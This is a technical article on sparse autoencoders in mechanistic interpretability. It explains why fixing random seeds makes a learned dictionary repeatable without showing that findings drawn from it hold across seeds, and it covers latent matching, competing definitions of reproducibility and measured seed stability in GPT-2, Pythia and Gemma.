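# Why fixing random seeds reproduces a sparse dictionary but not an interpretability finding

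## Sparse dictionaries, random seeds and what "reproducible" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. All the parts a trained SAE has learned make up its dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internals.

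Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a second run with different random numbers produces a partly different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two dictionaries for the language model Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their entries in common. The standard remedy in computing is to publish the seed, the number that determines all the random ones, so that others can repeat the run. Whether this also makes the conclusions people draw from a dictionary reproducible depends on what "reproducible" means, and different fields use the word in incompatible ways.

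### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main vector has 768 numbers. Researchers usually train SAEs because individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they are active in unrelated contexts, which makes a list of neuron values hard to interpret directly.

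An SAE approximates the activation vector $h$, which has $d$ entries, by adding up a few directions from a longer list of $F$ directions. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two steps are

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none of them negative. The output $z$ has $F$ entries, one for each latent, and $z_i$ measures how active latent $i$ is on this token. (Many papers call a latent a "feature".) The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction $e_i$ that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction is simply a weighted sum:

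$$\hat{h} = b_{dec} + z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2 + \dots + z_F e_F.$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

Here the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is an optional penalty on latent activity. Some pressure towards sparsity is necessary because an SAE with more latents than the activation has dimensions could otherwise copy its input perfectly without revealing any structure.

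There are two common ways to apply that pressure. The older one uses an L1 penalty, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is the sum of all the latent activations. Raising $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents active but also shrinks the activations that remain. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. This lets the experimenter choose the number of active latents directly, without a penalty term. The main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents with $k = 64$, so about 0.4% of the latents are active on any one token.

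Researchers also normally fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, a ReLU SAE could double a direction's length, halve the matching activation and produce the same reconstruction, so two equivalent dictionaries might have different weights.

Dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens.

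### What people infer from a dictionary

To interpret a latent, a researcher collects passages on which it is active and writes a short description of what they share. Language models now do much of this work. Paulo and Belrose graded such descriptions with a detection score between 0 and 1, which measures how well a description separates passages where the latent is active from those where it is not. One of their dictionaries covers part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Latent 12,314 in that dictionary is active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865.

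Someone could infer that Pythia 160M has a dedicated internal direction for country names in court citations. That inference is a finding, meaning a statement about the studied model with the dictionary as evidence. A finding can also be negative. An auditor might search a dictionary for a latent connected with deception, find none, and report that the model has no such direction. A negative finding depends much more on the dictionary, because it assumes that the SAE would have learned the direction if it were there.

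Some researchers have hoped for that kind of completeness. Paulo and Belrose cite proposals to list every feature in a model and then check safety properties, for example that the model will never lie. They observe that such plans seem to assume that the network has a single objective decomposition that an SAE could uncover.

Interpretability has no agreed procedure for auditing claims of this sort. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Although the dispute was not about SAEs, it shows why anything that lets outsiders check an interpretability result is appealing.

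### Seeds and configurations

Computers usually take their "random" numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence every time.

*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2017) illustrates this with a random walk that starts at zero and adds or subtracts one at random ten times. With the seed set to 1, every run on the same system follows the same path. With seed 439, the walk goes up ten times in a row, which is a valid outcome but a misleading picture of how the program usually behaves.

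The initial weights of the encoder and decoder matrices, which training then adjusts, are the most obvious source of randomness in SAE training. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged), so one set of starting directions determines the initial values of both.

The data add more randomness, since training code often samples passages from a large collection and shuffles their order. Dead latents, which stop activating at some point in training, can add still more, because some recipes use random draws to give them new weights partway through the run. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. Their remedy is an additional loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the reconstruction has missed.

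A "different seed" therefore means different things in different papers. Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights and showed both SAEs the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed controls both the initial weights and the choice of training and evaluation samples. A seed replicate is a run that differs from another only in its seed. Before comparing seed replicates across papers, a reader needs to know what the seed controls in each.

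Separate SAEs can also share a seed. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) uses seed 0 throughout, so latent $i$ starts as the same direction in all six SAEs it compares. Sometimes the sharing is less visible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from one seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to other researchers' reported success in matching latents between adjacent layers of those models.

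A seed can't reproduce a run without the configuration, which is everything else that defines the run. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical published list for an SAE: model, layer, optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), learning rate, batch size, dataset, context length, expansion factor (the number of latents divided by the size of the activation vector) and sparsity levels. The configuration also includes the number of training steps and any other optimiser settings.

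Software versions belong on the list as well. Benureau and Rougier's random walk with seed 1 begins −1, 0, 1, 0 under Python 2.7 to 3.2 but −1, −2, −1, −2 under Python 3.3 to 3.6, because Python's developers changed its random number module in between. Benureau and Rougier advise recording more about the environment than seems necessary. Changes to the code matter too. A generator produces its numbers in order, so adding one random draw before the SAE's weights are initialized changes all of their initial values, even if the seed stays the same. Hardware can also change the results, because graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next and round them differently.

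A fixed seed, also called a pinned seed, is one that researchers publish together with the configuration so that others can repeat the run.

### How to compare two dictionaries

The numbering of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of the encoder matrix and rearranging the columns of the decoder to match does not change the function the SAE computes. Comparing two SAEs therefore has to begin by pairing up latents that point in similar directions.

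The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one it equals the dot product, $e_i \cdot e'_j$.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in dictionary A with the most similar latent in dictionary B, so several latents in A may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every latent in B exactly once and maximises the average similarity of the pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching without trying every pairing, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that running the algorithm on dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary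 multi-core processor.

A toy case with three latents shows how the rules differ. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, so that each latent is an arrow in a plane. The arrows of dictionary A point at 0°, 30° and 120°, and those of dictionary B at 125°, 10° and 80°. The cosine similarities are:

| | B1 (125°) | B2 (10°) | B3 (80°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | −0.57 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| A2 (30°) | −0.09 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
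| A3 (120°) | 1.00 | −0.34 | 0.77 |

Pairing by number (A1 with B1, and so on) gives an average of 0.38, which makes the dictionaries wrongly appear to have little in common. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B2, and A3 with B1. One-to-one matching can use B2 only once, and its best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for an average of 0.87. Pairing A2 with B2 instead would leave A1 with B3 and lower the average to 0.70.

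Counting the latents that the dictionaries share also requires a matching threshold, the similarity above which two latents count as the same. The usual value is 0.7. At that threshold, all three latents in A have a match under the nearest-neighbour rule, but only two do under one-to-one matching, because the similarity between A2 and B3 is only 0.64. With a threshold of 0.6, all three would have a match under both rules.

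The choice of matching rule seems to matter much less on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching but found that nearest neighbours gave practically the same fraction of shared latents. Gerasimov and colleagues, who use nearest neighbours because they require less computation, checked their results against the Hungarian algorithm. Of the latents that matched under either rule, 97.8% matched under both.

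The 0.7 cosine threshold is a convention, equivalent to an angle of about 46°. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so matches will hardly ever occur by chance. Calling two matched latents "the same" is still generous, since at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter test, in which a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction must both match the same partner at 0.7 or above. They also found that similarities fall into a high group and a low group, which gives some basis for drawing a line between them. The Supreme Court latent was in the low group. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words.

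Song and colleagues report the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing, ignoring signs and without using a threshold. In the toy case, this is the 0.87 above. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate each latent's reappearance probability, the chance that it has a match in a dictionary trained with another seed. They train $N$ further SAEs, count the number $X_i$ that contain a match for latent $i$, and take $\hat{p}_i = X_i/N$. A latent with matches in 19 of 95 further dictionaries would have an estimate of 0.2.

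### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) reviewed the sciences' conflicting vocabulary for reproducibility in *What does research reproducibility mean?* and proposed the terms methods reproducibility, results reproducibility and inferential reproducibility. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) adapted these terms to machine learning in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*.

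Methods reproducibility means that rerunning the original code gives the same results. For an SAE, it means that a second team can download the code, data and settings, train the SAE and get the published dictionary.

Results reproducibility means that a fresh implementation of the method gives statistically similar values. For example, a team might write its own training program from the published description and reach about the same reconstruction loss with the same number of active latents. Judging whether values are statistically similar requires knowing how much they normally vary, and Bouthillier and colleagues complain that deep learning papers seldom report this.

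Inferential reproducibility means that a different experimental setup leads to the same conclusion. If Pythia 160M really has a direction for country names in court citations, evidence for it should also appear in dictionaries trained with a different number of latents, different text or a different type of SAE. Changing only the seed is about the mildest variation available. Bouthillier and colleagues introduced the distinction because conclusions in their field, such as which image classifier is best, could change with the seed even when every run was repeatable.

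Other bodies define the terms differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, previously used the two words the other way round. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them, so badges from early and late 2020 can carry the same word but certify different things.

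| Source | Same code and data | New code or new data |
|---|---|---|
| Bouthillier and colleagues | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility (new code) |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability (new data) |
| ACM, until May 2020 | replicated | reproduced (new code) |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduced | replicated (new code) |

Other definitions are based on an experiment's conclusions. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) follow the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen, who considers an experiment reproducible when independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from it by following the original documentation. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* rejects equating reproducibility with rerunning the code, calling this too narrow. A team that calls its SAE study "fully reproducible"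 because it has published a seed is therefore correct by the National Academies' definition, but may have shown nothing about whether others would draw the same conclusions.

### The proposal to publish the seed

The proposal is that anyone who bases a finding on a dictionary should publish the seed and the full configuration, so that others can rebuild that dictionary and look at the same latents.

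The advice to fix random seeds comes from general practice in computational science. Bouthillier and colleagues drily describe it as setting the seed to an arbitrary value and forgetting about it. AAAI, which runs one of the large AI conferences, included a version of this advice in its 2025 author checklist. If an algorithm depends on randomness, authors must state whether they have described how they set seeds well enough for others to replicate the results. They must also state whether they specify the processors, memory, operating system, library versions and final training settings they used. The checklist also covers the number of runs behind each result and some measure of variation, so AAAI does not treat fixing the seed as sufficient.

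SAE researchers already work this way in some cases. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) derives all its randomness from one master seed, 20260805. The code regenerates the training data from that seed and checks them against published hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change at all. SAE weights saved before and after training are also available, as are scripts that redraw the figures.

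There are good reasons to fix the seed. Benureau and Rougier point out that a repeatable run lets a researcher with a puzzling result rerun the computation and inspect any step. It can also prove that the program produced the published output. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout began the "reproducible research" movement in the 1990s for the same reasons. Small mistakes in code can cause serious errors in reported results, and outsiders can find them only if they have the code and the data. Fixing the seed also makes it easier to discuss individual SAE latents. A remark about "latent 12,314" means something only to people who have the same dictionary, because numbering differs between dictionaries.

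These benefits all fall under methods reproducibility. The proposal becomes contentious when an auditor rebuilds the dictionary, finds that latent 12,314 is active on the same court citations, and takes this as confirmation that the model has the direction.

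## A trained dictionary as one draw from many possible ones

Training an SAE is a computation with three inputs: the activation data $x$, the configuration $c$ and the seed $s$. Hardware effects aside, these inputs completely determine the trained dictionary $D$:

$$D = T(x, c, s).$$

Researchers have reasons for choosing their data and configuration, but rarely for choosing a seed. Song and colleagues, for example, used 42, 43 and 44, but other seeds would have worked just as well, and each would have produced a different dictionary.

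If $x$ and $c$ are fixed and $s$ is random, the possible values of $D$ form a probability distribution, and the published dictionary is one draw from it. Publishing the seed lets others repeat that draw but does not narrow the distribution. If the distribution is narrow, nearly every seed leads to the same latents and one draw represents the rest well, but if it is wide, a latent may be in the dictionary because of the particular seed used.

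In most of the experiments below, the seed sets only the initial weights, and every run gets the same data in the same order. This shared data order probably makes the dictionaries more alike than dictionaries from fully independent runs would be.

### The chance that a latent reappears

The reappearance probability measures the width of this distribution one latent at a time. Take one trained SAE as the anchor and let $e_i$ be the direction of its latent $i$. For a dictionary with directions $e'_1, \dots, e'_F$, trained with a fresh random seed, Gerasimov and colleagues define

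$$p_i = \Pr\left(\max_j \, \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge \theta\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the matching threshold of 0.7. With independent seeds, the number of matches $X_i$ in $N$ further runs follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate $\hat{p}_i = X_i/N$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$. For $N = 95$ the error is at most about 0.05. For $N = 2$ it can reach 0.35.

A single further run estimates each latent's probability of reappearing as either 0 or 1, which is nearly useless for that latent. The average over thousands of latents is much more informative about how reproducible the dictionary is overall. It equals the fraction of latents that the two dictionaries share, so if they share 42%, the average reappearance probability is roughly 0.42.

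### Measurements across seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on 8 billion tokens, using the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer, which processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M. Two SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents, counting a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder matched. The figure is the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026.

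They then added seven more seeds. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 0.42 chance of reappearing in each SAE, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have no counterpart. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, with a large group that almost never does and others that do most of the time. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

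The Llama 3 8B dictionaries that shared only 30% of their latents were larger, with 131,000 latents each. On Pythia, overlap also fell when the SAE had more latents or kept more of them active, and it rose with longer training. Latents that appeared in many SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also had descriptions that scored well.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 other SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four matches or fewer). They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

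They describe the distribution as having a large group near one end, a smaller group near the other and relatively few latents in the middle. But 38% of the latents still fall between the cut-offs, where reappearance is a matter of degree. These latents must average about 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75.

The unstable share depends on which layer the SAE is trained on. In a separate comparison of layers, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. At the same dictionary size, it was 4% or less for the three layers of Gemma 2 2B. Longer training reduced the share, but it had levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. As a control, the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of those latents were stable, so the agreement between seeds on the real model isn't simply a by-product of SAE training.

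Stability also depends heavily on the number of active latents, $k$. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in the SAEs from both other seeds. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$.

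Dead latents, which made up 69% of the dictionary, account for much of the collapse at $k = 256$, but not all of it, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable. Lowering the matching threshold to suit each dictionary did not eliminate the gap. "Stable" also means less here than in the GPT-2 experiment, since a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass both comparisons 64% of the time.

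### What the unstable latents contribute

The differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds would matter less if they were limited to latents that do very little. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking latents, which means setting their activations to zero before the decoder adds up the directions. They then measured the loss of explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures.

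Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so masking equal numbers of each would have biased the comparison in favour of the stable group. The team therefore masked four randomly chosen unstable latents for every stable one and repeated the draw ten times. Masking the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while masking a quarter as many stable ones reduced it substantially. The pattern was the same when the team put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

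Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent is active on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one is active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

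So most of the SAE's reconstruction comes from latents that other seeds would also produce. But both measures average over all tokens, so a latent for a rare context can matter a lot to an auditor and still have almost no effect on either average.

### Why many dictionaries fit the same data

The SAE loss is nonconvex. If it were convex, averaging the weights of two equally good SAEs would give one at least as good. But an SAE and a copy with its latents renumbered have the same loss, and averaging their weights blends each latent with an unrelated one, which gives a much worse SAE.

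Renumbering a dictionary's latents is harmless because the directions stay the same. But because the loss is nonconvex, it can also have local optima with different directions, meaning points where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to these local optima, though they had expected the optima to share more latents.

Some of the variation between seeds comes from how SAEs are trained rather than from the language model. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes the loss as having several equally deep basins, with different seeds falling into different ones. It traces part of the problem to standard training, which allows a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. The paper's alignment score is the dot product of a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction. In ordinary SAEs, many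 latents score near 1, but a substantial group scores near 0. Latents with higher scores also tended to have closer counterparts in a second SAE, with a correlation of 0.65. Forcing every score to equal 1 made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds.

#### Spare and scarce capacity

A second cause is a mismatch between the number of latents and the number of true directions in the data. Song and colleagues studied this with artificial data that had 80 known directions. The latents of an SAE with 160 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but two such SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. An SAE with spare latents learns several near-copies of a direction, and which copies it learns varies from run to run.

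They also tested SAEs with 80 latents for 800 true directions. Similarity to the true directions fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs fell to 0.60, because each SAE could represent only some of those directions.

Both conditions can occur in the same dictionary. When some groups of directions were more common in the artificial data than others, the SAE gave the common groups a disproportionate share of its latents. In one setting, a group that occurred twice as often received about 2.5 times as many. A dictionary may therefore have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones. On Pythia 160M, the rarest matched latents, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51 across seeds, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones.

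#### Several bases for one subspace

Even with the right number of latents, an SAE may have no unique solution. Suppose that part of a model's activity varies within a plane, evenly in all directions, and that an SAE has three latents for it. One seed might give latent directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions and can be reached by adding positive amounts of them.

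Take the point at 30° and distance 2 from the centre, which has coordinates (1.73, 1.00). The two dictionaries rebuild it as

$$2.31\,(1,\,0) + 1.15\,(-0.5,\,0.87) = (1.73,\,1.00),$$
$$2.31\,(0.5,\,0.87) + 1.15\,(0.5,\,-0.87) = (1.73,\,1.00).$$

Both dictionaries use two latents, with the same activations. Other points need fewer latents in one dictionary than in the other. The point at 0° needs one latent from the first dictionary and two from the second, while the point at 60° needs two from the first and one from the second. These differences cancel over the whole plane because the second dictionary is the first rotated by 60°, and evenly spread data look the same after a rotation. If the encoder rotates too, the loss stays the same.

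The closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so at the usual threshold the dictionaries have no latents in common. Yet they describe the same plane. A set rotated by any other angle would describe it equally well, and only the seed determines which one training reaches. If all angles were equally likely, each latent would have a reappearance probability of 0.76, because the nearest direction is always within 60° and counts as a match if it is within about 46°. Latents in a plane can therefore have a fairly high reappearance probability even though no direction is special.

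Gerasimov and colleagues built a larger version of this case. They created 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to a single plane, and made each artificial activation by adding eight randomly chosen directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions with almost every seed. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned were much more similar across seeds than expected by chance. Rotation within the plane alone would have produced more matches, as the three-latent example shows, so the learned latents probably also pointed partly outside the plane.

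The unstable latents of GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. They spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace that held them in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. That subspace was still large, with an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues present the choice of basis as one mechanism that can make latents unstable and do not claim that it explains every case.

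If an SAE can pick almost any basis for a subspace, two latents might match only because they happen to lie close together in it. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents were active. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the activations of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent. Matched latents therefore seem to be real counterparts. This is compatible with the subspace explanation, which is needed for the latents that fail to match.

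### When the dictionary is unique

Song and colleagues argue that seed dependence is less inevitable than these results suggest. Their starting point is a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. Write a dictionary as a matrix $A$ with $F$ columns, one for each direction, and call a list of activations $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are not zero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if

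$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f \text{ and } f'.$$

Different sparse combinations are guaranteed to give different vectors if and only if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

The theorem concerns two dictionaries that both satisfy the condition and both rebuild the same activations exactly from $k$-sparse combinations. There is a set of

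$$n = k \binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse combinations such that, if the activations include the vectors these produce, the two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. Having more latents than dimensions does not by itself make a dictionary arbitrary.

Song and colleagues list three requirements for applying the theorem to a TopK SAE. At most $k$ latents may be active, which TopK guarantees. The reconstruction error must be close to zero on sufficiently varied data. Finally, decoding a sparse combination and then encoding the result must return roughly the same combination, which implies the spark condition.

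Real SAEs don't come close to meeting all of these conditions. The main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variance unexplained. For 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ sparse combinations as a sufficient number, though this may be far more than necessary. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. In a small artificial test with 16 true directions in eight dimensions and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 combinations, but TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions with 50,000 random ones. SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.63.

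The spark condition also shows where uniqueness fails. The plane example violates it for any $k$ above 1, because three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be independent, so the condition can hold only if $k$ is at most $d/2$. Pythia 70M has 512-dimensional activations, so the unstable SAEs with $k = 256$ are exactly at that limit.

For language models, Song and colleagues offer empirical evidence but no formal guarantee. Their TopK SAEs had an average similarity across seeds of 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

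### The disagreement over TopK

An average similarity of 0.82 and a shared fraction of 42% seem hard to reconcile, especially since both come from TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | output of the sixth MLP | main vector after layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
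| Measure | share of latents with a match at 0.7 or above in both encoder and decoder | average decoder similarity of matched pairs |
| Result | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The choice of measure accounts for only part of the gap. In the SAEs of Song and colleagues, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and the average was 0.82. These figures imply that more than 42% of all pairs would pass the usual threshold of 0.7. Requiring the encoders to match too would lower that share by an unknown amount.

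Dictionary size may contribute, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, but it cannot be the whole explanation either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, using the main vector after layer 7, and 57% of the latents were stable, so the average reappearance probability must have been at least 0.54. Across their other models and layers, larger dictionaries sometimes had more unstable latents and sometimes fewer. Training length does not explain the difference, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased the overlap.

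Reproducibility probably depends on tuning. Song and colleagues tried six values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest consistency, which on Pythia was $k = 20$. A typical TopK SAE, not tuned for agreement between seeds, may do worse. A smaller $k$ also helped in the other studies. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12% but improved the reconstruction, so someone who tunes for reconstruction accuracy will tend to choose a less reproducible dictionary.

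Studies disagree on whether TopK is more or less seed-dependent than the older L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more stable. In their comparison of SAEs with about 60 active latents, 0.3% of latents were unstable with L1 and 10% with TopK, though the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues found the reverse, with an average similarity of 0.47 for L1 and 0.82 for TopK.

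Dead latents may be one reason the ranking reversed. Many latents in the L1 SAEs of Song and colleagues were dead or almost never active, and their near-zero similarities pulled down the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term to keep latents alive. The L1 recipes also handled the length of the decoder directions differently. Because the studies differed in model, recipe and measure, we cannot tell from their figures which of these differences reversed the ranking.

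## What a fixed seed leaves untested

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how far conclusions about image classifiers change with the seed, and their argument applies to dictionaries too.

### Rankings that change with the seed

Researchers who compare image classifiers often train each network architecture once and rank the architectures by accuracy on the same test images. To find out how far such rankings depend on the seed, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten architectures on six standard datasets, using ten seeds for each combination. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training images. To simulate training each architecture only once, they picked one of its ten runs on each dataset at random, ranked the architectures for that dataset, and repeated this 1,000 times.

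Anyone with the seeds behind one of these rankings can retrain the same ten networks and get the same order. But on the easier datasets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), the architectures' accuracies overlapped so much that other seeds often produced a different winner. The order was more stable on CIFAR100 (photographs of 100 kinds of object). Someone who trains each architecture only once cannot tell whether other seeds would change the order.

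Tuning the training settings separately for each architecture and dataset did not remove the overlap. But some conclusions held up. For example, the larger of two VGG networks was consistently better than the smaller one.

Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish the architecture that researchers want to learn about from a single trained network, which is only a probe for studying it. Fixing the seed can limit the conclusion to that one network. In SAE research, the dictionary is the probe and a language model is the object of study.

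The language model also comes from a single training run with its own seed, but a finding about Pythia 160M concerns the released weights from that run and need not hold for a Pythia retrained from scratch. The SAE's seed has no effect on the language model, so if changing it changes the conclusion, the conclusion was partly about the SAE.

### The argument premise by premise

Applied to dictionaries, the argument runs as follows:

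1. A finding is a statement about the language model.
2. The dictionary that serves as evidence depends on the SAE's seed as well as on the language model.
3. The finding may therefore depend on something in the dictionary that another seed would have changed.
4. Training again with the same seed produces the same dictionary, so it adds no independent observation.
5. Exact repetition is therefore no evidence that the finding is stable across seeds.

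The comparisons between seeds in the previous section support the second premise. The third is only that a finding *may* depend on the seed. Many findings probably don't, but repeating a run exactly cannot show which ones.

The fourth premise is a point about sample size. Let $q$ be the probability that a dictionary trained with a random seed supports the finding. A team that trains $n$ dictionaries can estimate $q$ by the fraction that support it. If any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of this estimate is

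$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr],$$

which is the variance that a smaller number of independent runs would give:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ with independent seeds, where $\rho = 0$, but only 1 with exact reruns, where $\rho = 1$, however large $n$ is. For $q = 0.5$, a hundred independent seeds would give a standard error of 0.05, while a hundred exact reruns would give 0.5, the same as a single run.

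Exact reruns also shouldn't make an auditor more confident that a finding holds across seeds. Suppose an auditor with one dictionary thinks it equally likely that 95% of seeds would support the finding and that only 20% would. An exact rerun is certain to support it in both cases, so even a hundred reruns would leave the two cases equally likely. But if a dictionary from one new seed supports the finding, the probability of the 95% case rises to 83%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 6%.

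A matching rerun confirms that the code and settings produce the published dictionary, but it would match even if only one seed in five supported the finding.

A single dictionary can also help predict which of its latents are stable. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict stability from six statistics of one training run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to be stable, though the team had expected the opposite. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

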